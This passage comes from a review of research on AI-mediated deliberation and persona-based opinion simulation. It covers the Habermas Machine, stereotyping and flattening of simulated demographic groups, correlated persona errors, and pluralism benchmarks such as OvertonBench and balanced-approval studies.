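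Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, criticise the system for applying fairness only after a model has written the drafts. Their alternative builds a statement token by token, as CHOIR does, with a separate language model representing each participant. It searches for the text to which the least satisfied participant's model assigns the highest probability. It did better than the Habermas Machine for that participant. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the search directly optimises that participant's score, which comes from a model rather than a person.

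Using predicted rankings could also lead to unequal treatment. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may mispredict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions made about them. This safeguard would be useful for persona systems too, but they have no real participants to check the predictions.

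Another objection is that the Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, which may make them more candid but gives them little chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede the point but reply that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. They leave open whether people need to meet for an agreement to last.

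### Larger groups and later tests

The experiments used groups of no more than five participants, although Tessler and colleagues present the ability to include far more people as one of the system's main attractions. In 2026, they warned that seeking the endorsement of a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and they proposed merging in stages to address this. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, merge those statements in clusters of ten, and then merge the ten results.

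Merging in stages could disadvantage a minority that is spread evenly across tables. If 10% of residents oppose a plan, each table has about one opponent. If each table's statement mentions that person's view only in passing, the next stage would receive 100 statements in favour and none against. Grouping the opponents at ten tables would preserve their case as a separate input, but would lose the mixed discussion that the process is meant to encourage.

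No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment with new participants. The closest later evidence is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which reports two Google DeepMind studies with 879 participants. Groups of three discussed in a live text chat how to divide real money between charities, and having a language model facilitate the chat did not significantly improve consensus. The task involved no written statement or simulated election, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it does suggest that adding a model to a discussion isn't enough by itself.

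The system has also not been tested in real politics. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith when a decision has real consequences, and whether some would learn to misstate their opinions to shift the result.

*Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediation reduces the mediator's work but still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would allow far more people to take part, but it would bring back the basic problem of persona systems, since someone would have to check that each representative still argued for the views of the person it represented.

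### Minority views in summaries of many opinions

A simpler way to merge real opinions is to give them all to a model and ask for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a study announced by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested this using a dataset of 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance.

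To measure representation, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion, read a model's summary of other people's opinions on the same question, and rated how well it reflected their own perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and said whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict these responses from a person's opinion and a summary, and used its predictions to score 18 summarising models from 0 to 1.

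GPT-5-Mini had the highest average score across the four ratings (0.622), and Qwen3 0.6B had the lowest (0.550). Scores improved as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. A model that can fit a thousand opinions into its prompt may therefore gain little from most of them.

The models' shortfall in representing self-described minority opinions reached 0.08 on whether tariffs would help or harm the country, and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. According to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the models were more likely to overlook minority opinions on tariffs because few people said they were in the minority. A gap of 0.08 is large, since the best and worst models differed by no more than 0.1 on representation.

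These scores are predictions, and they correlate with people's actual ratings of representation at only 0.50. "Minority" here means people who believed most Americans disagreed with them, and some may have been wrong. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size because it was the same in every model and on both questions.

The evidence on input order is weaker. The study lists it in the abstract as a possible source of bias but reports no consistent order effect. Its main comparisons vary the number of opinions, the topic, the type of question and the model.

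The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight, whereas these summaries represented them less well than everyone else. We can't tell whether the election and the critiques caused this difference, because the Habermas Machine study merged about five opinions while the other study merged a thousand, and they measured representation differently. Running the summarising models on the same opinions with and without a critique round would show how much of the minority's lost representation its own critiques could restore.

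## Tests for stereotypes: what simulated groups get wrong and averaging does not remove

Personas can't object when a statement misrepresents them, as real participants can, so a system that merges personas has to be right about its groups from the start. The argument that its merged answer represents people rests on three premises: that each persona's output resembles its group's real answers, that the errors are independent and so cancel when the system combines many outputs, and that if the merged total matches the whole population, the predictions for the groups must be good too.

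Each premise fails often enough to matter. The one about totals is the most troublesome because many evaluations check only the total, which can look good even when the other two premises fail.

### How closely personas resemble their groups

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared persona outputs with answers from members of 16 groups in the United States, who answered as themselves, and from outsiders, who answered as they imagined a member would. The study had 3,200 participants and used four models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Wizard Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

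When asked what life is like for the group, the personas often sounded more like the outsiders imitating it than like its members. Six measures on four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The outputs were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Online text rarely records its author's identity, and outsiders write at least as much of the text that mentions a group as its members do.

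This effect did not appear when personas judged whether messages were toxic, so it depends on the task. The lack of variety within a group was more general. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to take only three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues call this flattening a group, as distinct from flattening the differences between groups. Making GPT-4's output more random did not fix the problem, because the text became incoherent before it was as varied as the human answers. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but did not make them match.

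Prompt wording also affects stereotyping in newer models. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine prompt formats on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The formats combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying race and gender. Using a name and presenting the traits as answers in an interview both reduced stereotyped wording in the personas' self-descriptions. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas fared worst overall. When the prompt asked Gemma 3 27B in English to think of a Hispanic person, 69.5% of the self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none in the interview format.

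Better wording improved survey answers less. On OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate of the five models, the interview format reduced the average distance between simulated and real American groups from about 0.14 to 0.12, where random answers would score 0.25. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers. The Llama model usually identified a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave one option a probability above 0.999, which left almost no disagreement within the group.

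A persona prompt can make a prediction worse than using no persona. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and compared the predicted spread of ratings with that of real annotators. Without a persona, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best.

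Adding a persona helped 10 of the 11 plain pretrained models. On instruction-trained models, it brought ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, but further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The damage was greatest for offensiveness, where the persona of a Black woman reduced similarity to Black women's real ratings by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows how far each group's average rating actually lies from the average of all annotators, and how far the persona moved the instruction-trained models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

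| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: persona's effect | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: persona's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

In offensiveness ratings, the Black persona exaggerates a real difference by about half, and the female persona produces one that does not exist. In politeness ratings, the Asian persona shifts the ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues write that personas raise offensiveness ratings regardless of the group, but their own figures show that the White and male personas lower them. Only politeness ratings rise for every group.

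A strong reaction to a persona prompt is not evidence of accuracy. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that choosing the version that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the fit to human surveys. Recalibrating the model's confidence removed most of the loss in fit, but the model still sometimes put the groups in the wrong order. The more responsive version was always the one with additional training, so something else about that training may have caused the loss.

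Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that no fixed persona can reproduce how a particular person changes with the situation. The same person may behave differently as an employee and as a parent, for example. This is a smaller problem for merging systems, which mostly need group averages, than for simulations of individuals.

### Two traits in the prompt, one in the answer

Merging systems often define a group by several traits, such as age, gender and religion. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether models use all the traits they receive. They asked eight models from five organisations how 1,000 people with a given profile would answer survey questions. The profiles combined up to three of seven traits: age, gender, race, income, political party, religion and education. They compared the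 models' estimates with real answers from 15 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, held from 2017 to 2021. Every profile had at least 20 real respondents.

The test uses the model's errors to infer which traits affected an answer. Suppose a question has three options (the numbers are invented). For Republicans, the errors in the model's predicted shares are +10, −10 and 0 percentage points. For Black respondents, they are 0, +8 and −8. If the model used both traits, its errors for Black Republicans should be about the sum of these, or +10, −2 and −8. If they are +10, −9 and −1 instead, the model has answered almost as if the prompt had mentioned only "Republican".

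For each pair of traits and each question, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the pair's errors looked more like the sum of the two traits' separate errors or like the errors for one trait alone. They looked more like the errors for one trait in 75.3% to 81.2% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, though these two newer models answered only two of the 15 survey rounds.

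These percentages need a baseline, because the single-trait explanation can win with either of the two traits. Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's real errors and its variation between runs. In these cases, one trait won 40.3% of the time when both traits had contributed fully and 84.3% of the time when only one had. GPT-4o-mini's actual rate of 78.4% is 87% of the way from the lower figure to the higher one.

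All of a model's outputs share some error, and adding the errors for two traits counts that shared error twice, which puts the sum at a disadvantage. After correcting for this, Rennard and Xypolopoulos still placed every model at least 80% of the way towards using only one trait.

How the models were asked made little difference either. One trait dominated the answer in 75.3% to 83.4% of cases across five model families and three answer formats: a predicted distribution for 1,000 people, one simulated person at a time, and the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. Telling the models explicitly to integrate both identities did not help GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then relied on one trait even more.

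For simulated groups with three traits, the full combination gave the best explanation in only 7.8% to 10.0% of cases. By contrast, a real group defined by two traits differs from the population by close to the sum of the differences for each trait, and real groups become more distinctive as more traits are combined.

Which trait the models keep has little to do with which trait matters more. They kept the more influential trait 53% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50% to 52%. Compared with the traits' real influence, five of the models kept gender 12.5 percentage points too often, race 9.5 points too rarely and religion 5.0 points too rarely. GPT-4o-mini dropped minority identities in particular, keeping Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish identities 19 to 23 points too rarely and White identity 16 points too often.

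In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the neglect of race and religion was present before instruction training. The harm that Occhipinti and colleagues measured appeared only after that training. The two problems may therefore have different causes, and changing the instruction training might fix one without affecting the other.

The result means that a long list of personas can give a merging system much less information than it appears to. Personas for Black Republicans and White Republicans, for example, may often both simulate a generic Republican. Merging them counts that identity twice, while the views specific to Black Republicans may be missing entirely.

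### Why additional personas stop helping

Imperfect personas could still give a good total if their errors cancelled. How far they cancel depends on how much error the personas share. Let a persona's error be the gap between its output and its group's real answer. Suppose the errors have an average of b and a variance of s², and any two personas' errors have a correlation of r. The expected squared error of an equal average of K outputs is then

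b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/K).

The b² term comes from a bias that all the personas share, so averaging does not reduce it. The s²r term comes from personas tending to err together on the same questions. Only the last term shrinks as K grows.

With a shared bias of b = 0.1, a standard deviation of s = 0.2 and a correlation between personas' errors of r = 0.5, one persona has an expected squared error of 0.050. Averaging three personas reduces it to 0.037 and averaging ten reduces it to 0.032, but adding more cannot bring it below 0.030. If the same initial error of 0.050 came from uncorrelated errors with no shared bias, averaging ten personas would reduce it to 0.005.

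Some systems assume that personas' errors are independent. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses the formula τ²/N for the variance of N combined personas and partly relies on it to justify using four. By that formula, four personas cut the variance to 25% of a single persona's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall only to 62.5%.

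Measured correlations between personas' errors are well above zero. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared the errors of a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The advocate's and the expert's errors correlated at 0.86 overall, while the sceptic's and the advocate's correlated at 0.52 overall and as low as 0.29 on one dataset. Under majority rule, two personas that make the same mistakes can still outvote a third that has noticed something different.

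Voting can still improve accuracy somewhat when the correlation is below one. In the story-comparison task from the first section, where Upravitelev and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.46, a vote of 31 personas raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 71.9% to 74.5% and Qwen3 14B's from 69.1% to 74.3%. The gains levelled off as the number of personas approached 30. For nearly every item, at least one persona had the right answer, but this is likely when 31 personas choose between two options, and voting does not identify which persona is right.

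The largest test of shared error used no personas. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. Each model answered every question about 350 times. A model's repeated answers to a question varied independently, but around the wrong value. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906.

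At a correlation of 0.906, 30 answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Combining 30 reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Persona prompts should add more variety than repeating the same prompt, so 0.906 is probably too high for a persona system. But variety helps only if the answers have different errors, and a persona prompt can move every answer in the same wrong direction.

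There is evidence that persona outputs share errors. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared a model's errors for a two-trait profile with its errors for a random trait outside the profile. The typical similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern of errors.

The politeness ratings in the table above show how a shared shift survives averaging. The real differences for White, Black and Asian annotators average to zero, but the three personas' effects average to +0.028, so merging the personas equally would raise the rating. Here the shift helps, because without personas the models rated the emails as less polite than people did, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.58. On a task where the models already rate too high, the same shift would add to the error.

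Using several models helps a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with using each model alone, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Debate between agents was less useful, because three rounds reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the agents' shared error almost unchanged.

### A correct total from wrong groups

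The merged total is a weighted sum of the groups' answers, so many sets of group answers give the same total. In the first section's example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model swaps the answers of two equal-sized groups (80% and 20% for option A). The total is still correct, but each group's prediction is off by 60 points. A stereotype that reversed the two groups' views would produce the same result, and a comparison with national results would not detect it.

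Unequal group sizes would expose this particular swap. If the first group made up 70% of the population, the real total would be 62% and the model's total 38%. But other errors would still cancel. For two groups with population shares w₁ and w₂, the total is correct whenever

w₁ × (error for group 1) = −w₂ × (error for group 2).

When two groups' errors cancel in a population-weighted total, the smaller group's error can be larger in proportion to the difference in size. If a majority makes up 90% of the population, a 5-point error in its prediction can cancel a 45-point error in the opposite direction for the remaining 10%. An accurate total is therefore weakest as evidence about small minorities, which are often the groups that designers add personas to represent.

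Persona prompts can make errors worse for small groups while barely changing the overall score. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B up to eight traits of real American respondents to the World Values Survey. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, adding personas did not clearly improve overall results. Results for most questions barely changed, but a few questions and underrepresented groups had disproportionately large distortions.

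Many studies would not detect stereotypes in simulated groups. *Missing the Margins* (2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, and 29% of the papers reached positive conclusions. Of those, 30% had not tested the models across several demographic categories or within their subcategories. *Demographic Pluralism* did compare its simulated groups with real respondents, but even a low average subgroup error doesn't show whether a system preserves the differences between groups.

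### Measuring flattening and exaggeration

Flattening means simulated groups differ from one another less than the real groups do, and exaggeration means they differ more. The same model can do both. In one of Rennard and Xypolopoulos's examples, 22% of people earning at least $100,000 would have to change their answers about worrying over bills to match the general population. GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the difference right but put it at 55%. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 23%, but the model gave them the same answers as everyone else.

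Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure of both errors for simulated national surveys. It first calculates how far countries lie from their common average:

CD = average over all questions q and countries c of D(p_cq ‖ p̄_q).

Here p_cq is the distribution of answers to question q in country c, p̄_q is the equal-weight average of all the countries' distributions, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms. Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is then

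CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers.

A CDP of 100% means that the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. Lower values indicate flattening, and higher values indicate exaggeration.

The formula uses the divergence rather than its square root, the distance, so the percentages look more extreme than the differences they measure. Suppose 80% of people say "yes" in one country and 20% in another, but the model predicts 65% and 35%. Each prediction is half as far from the 50% average as the real answer, yet CDP is only 23%.

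Chae and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, and Llama 2 13B on six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three countries. They simulated 300 people per country with each of three methods. The simplest prompt described only an average person born and living in the country. Another method expanded one-line descriptions into characters. The most detailed, based on a system called DeepPersona, added demographics, personality, values and lifestyle.

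The table gives the World Values Survey results for the simplest and the most detailed methods. Error is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from each country's real answers.

| Model | Error, country only | Error, detailed persona | CDP, country only | CDP, detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.402 | 0.339 | 289% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.297 | 0.133 | 461% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.247 | 0.085 | 439% | 27% |
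| Llama 2 13B | 0.251 | 0.224 | 184% | 14% |

The detailed personas had the lowest error of the three methods in six of eight combinations of model and survey. But in all eight they reduced the differences between countries the most, preserving only 14% to 59% of the real divergence. Naming only the country exaggerated the divergence to between 184% and 501% of its real size. Choosing the method with the lowest error would therefore usually have meant choosing the one that made the countries most alike.

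The usual measure of fit barely changes with flattening because real differences between countries are small compared with the models' errors. Chae and colleagues replaced each country's World Values Survey answers with the six-country average, which removed every national difference. The resulting error was only 9.3% of the models' median error, and it was 2.3% on the personality test. A method can easily gain more by improving its general accuracy than it loses by erasing these differences.

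The models may not have caused all of this flattening. The detailed method drew traits from a fixed list that didn't depend on the country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German were equally likely to be religious. When the prompt named only the country, it was identical for all 300 simulated people there. If most of them gave the same answer, the countries would look more sharply divided than they are, which may explain the exaggeration.

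CDP measures only the size of the differences. If the model in the earlier example swapped the two countries and predicted 20% and 80%, it would still score 100%. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. With the third method, Gemma 3 4B scored 99% on the World Values Survey, even though it predicted nearly twice Kenya's real divergence from the average and less than 40% of Australia's and India's. CDP is therefore most useful alongside separate errors for each group and a check that the groups are in the right order.

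### When merging reduces stereotypes and when it blends them

Averaging numerical answers can cancel out a stereotype's errors when they point in opposite directions. Suppose 40%, 50% and 60% of three equal-sized groups support a policy, and a model exaggerates these shares to 20%, 50% and 80%. The average is still the correct 50%, although the predictions for two of the groups are exaggerated. If the model also assumed that every group was 15 points more supportive, it would predict 35%, 65% and 95%, which average to 65%. Adding more personas with the same bias would not correct this error.

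Opposite errors don't cancel in the same way when a system merges texts. If one persona writes that older people fear technology and another that young people trust it blindly, a summary may repeat both stereotypes and could look balanced because it covers two perspectives. Lowering the weight of an inaccurate persona would limit its influence, but would also give less say to the group it is meant to represent.

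The results are better when the task is to avoid an unsupported assumption. Multi-Persona Thinking reduced stereotyped answers on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where a persona can help by pointing out that the text contains no evidence for the assumption. This doesn't require knowing what the persona's group thinks. Opinion questions have no such neutral answer, so the system needs accurate information about the groups.

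Real survey data can supply some of that information. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the answers of two-trait groups by adding the real results for each trait and subtracting the population's:

estimate for A and B = result for A + result for B − result for the population.

If 40% of the population, 55% of Republicans and 30% of Black respondents support a policy, the formula gives an estimate of 45% for Black Republicans (40 + 15 − 10). On average, about 6% of respondents would have to change their answers for these estimates to match the real groups, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's persona outputs. Applying the same formula to the model's own single-trait predictions gave slightly worse results than asking it about the pair directly. GPT-4o-mini's main problem was therefore wrong information about single traits, which a better way of combining its predictions could not correct.

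Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend judging simulated groups against multilevel regression and post-stratification, a standard statistical method for estimating the opinions of small groups from survey data. This is a more demanding comparison than random guessing or a model without personas, but it requires survey answers to the same question, and Demographic Pluralism is meant for questions that no survey has covered.

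## OvertonBench and balanced approval: asking people whether one answer represents them

Survey data can show whether a persona predicted its group's opinions, but finding out whether members of the group recognise their own view in a merged text requires asking them. Most tests of written answers don't do this. In *Modular Pluralism*, for example, annotators only judged which of two answers looked more pluralistic. The Habermas Machine's participants did rate its statements, but a model had written those statements from the participants' own opinions. Two newer studies asked people about answers that models wrote without their input.

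### How OvertonBench finds the views on a question

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about politics, such as tariffs and gun control, and 45 are about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant answered three questions, and for each one did the following:

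1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models in random order and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, most of them by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which views exist. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it, so the viewpoints are distinct but overlap.

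An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the answer at least 4 on average. The score for a question is the share of viewpoints covered, and a model's OvertonScore is the average of these scores over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

On gun control, for instance, the algorithm found six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that stricter laws would reduce violence (61% of participants) and that some regulation is compatible with gun rights (5%). It scored 0.33 (2/6) unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none.

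An average can hide a satisfied majority. If five people share a viewpoint and rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as missing, although three of the five feel fully represented.

Some viewpoints are also held by very few people. Each question had about 60 participants, and the algorithm divided them into as many as 19 groups. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one of six viewpoints, and one participant (1.7%) held it. In the unweighted score, that person's rating counted as much as the average rating of the largest group.

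### What the models scored

The table shows scores that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty. The last column gives the scores predicted by an automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | All questions | Everyday values | Politics | Politics, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.492 | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.433 | 0.289 | 0.226 |
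| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.395 | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.445 | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.427 | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.282 | 0.292 |

The average was 0.39, so a typical answer left more than half of the viewpoints unrepresented. Across all questions, only Gemma 3 27B differed significantly from the average. The ranking also depended on the subject, with DeepSeek V3 first on everyday values and last on politics.

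On the weighted version, the average was 0.48 and DeepSeek V3 again did best, with 0.53. An imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, more than any of the other seven models. Those seven therefore often failed to represent the most common view as well as the rare ones.

None of the eight systems merges personas, but their answers can be scored as a set. If a viewpoint counts as covered whenever at least one of the eight answers covers it, the score rises to 0.69. A merged text would probably score lower, because someone who felt represented by a whole answer may feel less represented when their view gets one sentence among several. It is also unclear how close to 1 any single text can get, since participants rated no human-written answers.

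### How well an automated judge matched people

Asking 1,208 people about every new system is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the ratings on the political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a participant's written opinion and their ratings of seven answers, and predicted their rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of those seven ratings as the prediction was off by 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate.

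The paper's headline figure is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and automated scores. But the researchers replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so each ranking they compared still contained seven human scores. Ranking all eight models by the automated judge's scores in the table gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. The correlation rises to 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. The human scores are close together, so even a good judge would get some of the order wrong, but 0.88 greatly overstates how well this judge can replace people.

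Scores for newer models are therefore provisional. On the political questions, the judge gave Grok 4 a score of 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188. The OP-Bench results for Modular Pluralism described earlier are also provisional, because Fu and colleagues used an automated judge on all 60 questions and the check by Poole-Dayan and colleagues covered only 15 of them.

### Approval from both sides

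Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked instead whether people who disagree about an issue can approve of the same answer. They define a politically neutral answer as one that reaches "maximum equal approval". This means that no other answer is more popular with one side without being less popular with the other, and that, among the answers that meet this condition, the neutral answer has the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

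Suppose the two sides' approval (invented numbers) is 0.8 and 0.4 for the first answer, 0.7 and 0.6 for the second, 0.65 and 0.65 for the third, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the fourth. The third answer is the neutral one. The fourth also has no gap, but both sides prefer the third, so it fails the first condition.

The study had 7,434 American participants and covered 20 divisive issues, including abortion, deportation and the death penalty. For each issue, Stray and colleagues took ten questions, some neutral and some heated, nearly all from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick answered them in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. Each participant stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

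GPT-5.4 wrote the two one-sided texts, then merged them into the balanced answer by shortening them to equal length and adding a neutral opening and closing paragraph. This is close to merging two personas with equal weighting, except that the personas represent positions on an issue rather than demographic groups.

The table shows average approval among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, from 0 (strongly disagree with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strongly agree).

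| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

On each of the 20 issues, at least one of the eight kinds of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 issues. Both sides can therefore approve of the same answer to a divisive question, although the approval is mild. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and 0.60 could mean that 60% of people agreed, 20% were neutral and 20% disagreed.

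The merged answer scored 0.08 higher than GPT-5.4's default answer with conservatives and 0.03 lower with liberals. This is some of the best evidence that merging perspectives can make an answer acceptable to more people. But Stray and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 with an instruction to present both sides, so the two separate drafts may have contributed nothing. That comparison matters because, in the health study by Shetty and colleagues, a one-sentence instruction covered more values than merging did.

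People's approval of the balanced answer, which included the other side's views, was about 8% lower on average than their approval of an answer written for their own side. The drop reached 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question didn't have two sides.

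Age, sex, ethnicity and employment had almost no effect on approval once the analysis accounted for the issue, the answer and the person's side. Demographic groups could still matter, because the analysis tested only whether a group approved more or less of answers in general. It didn't test whether Black participants, for instance, found their reasons for a position missing from a particular kind of answer.

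### Why coverage and approval can diverge

In the earlier car-free streets example, suppose one answer sets out all three positions with the harshest arguments for each, and another says only that streets should be safe and that the city should listen to everyone. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 residents might approve of each answer, with the size of each group in brackets.

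| Answer | Views stated | Expansion (50) | Exemptions (30) | Keep access (20) | Total approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three positions | 3 of 3 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 34 |
| Bland statement | 0 of 3 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 69 |

The first answer has perfect coverage, but about two-thirds of residents don't approve of it, perhaps because each group dislikes how the others describe it in their arguments. Twice as many residents approve of the second answer, although it contains nobody's position. A developer who selected answers by approval alone would choose this bland answer.

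OvertonBench's question should identify the bland answer, since a resident can approve of it without feeling that it represents their view. But people may not distinguish approval from representation so clearly. In the study by Stray and colleagues, agreement with "This AI response includes my view" correlated with approval, and the two measures gave similar overall results.

Stray and colleagues object that including more perspectives in an answer always improves its OvertonScore, even if the answer becomes hard to read. This follows from the score's definition, but it may not hold in the test, because participants rate the whole text. An extra paragraph for one group could lower another group's average rating from 4.1 to 3.9, which would remove the second group's view from the score.

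### Coverage needs validity

Neither study directly penalises an answer for including a view that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani address this with validity, the share of an answer's views that people hold, which they pair with coverage. Suppose residents hold five views and an answer presents three of them. Its coverage is 60% and its validity is 100%. The system then adds five more personas, which contribute one more view that residents hold and four that they don't. Coverage rises to 80%, but validity falls to 50%. Each extra persona may add a real view or an invented one. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend removing duplicates, so that a system can't get credit for stating one position three ways.

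Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured a similar pair of quantities on creative tasks. They counted a human response as covered if some model response was close to it in meaning, and a model response as within the human range if it was close to some human response. When the task was to list unusual uses for a common object, making the output of five open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) more random raised their average coverage from 21% to 50% but lowered the share of model responses within the human range from 97% to 92%.

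A second sample of people scored 89% for coverage and only 90% for validity. One in ten human responses therefore looked invalid because nobody in the first sample had given a similar one. Low validity can mean that a model invented views or that the researchers asked too few people, and the second explanation is more likely for small minorities.

### PluralEval: views from discussions nobody staged

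People may give a researcher different reasons for their views than they give one another. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions and groups the ones that match. A model then checks how many of these distinct opinions an answer expresses.

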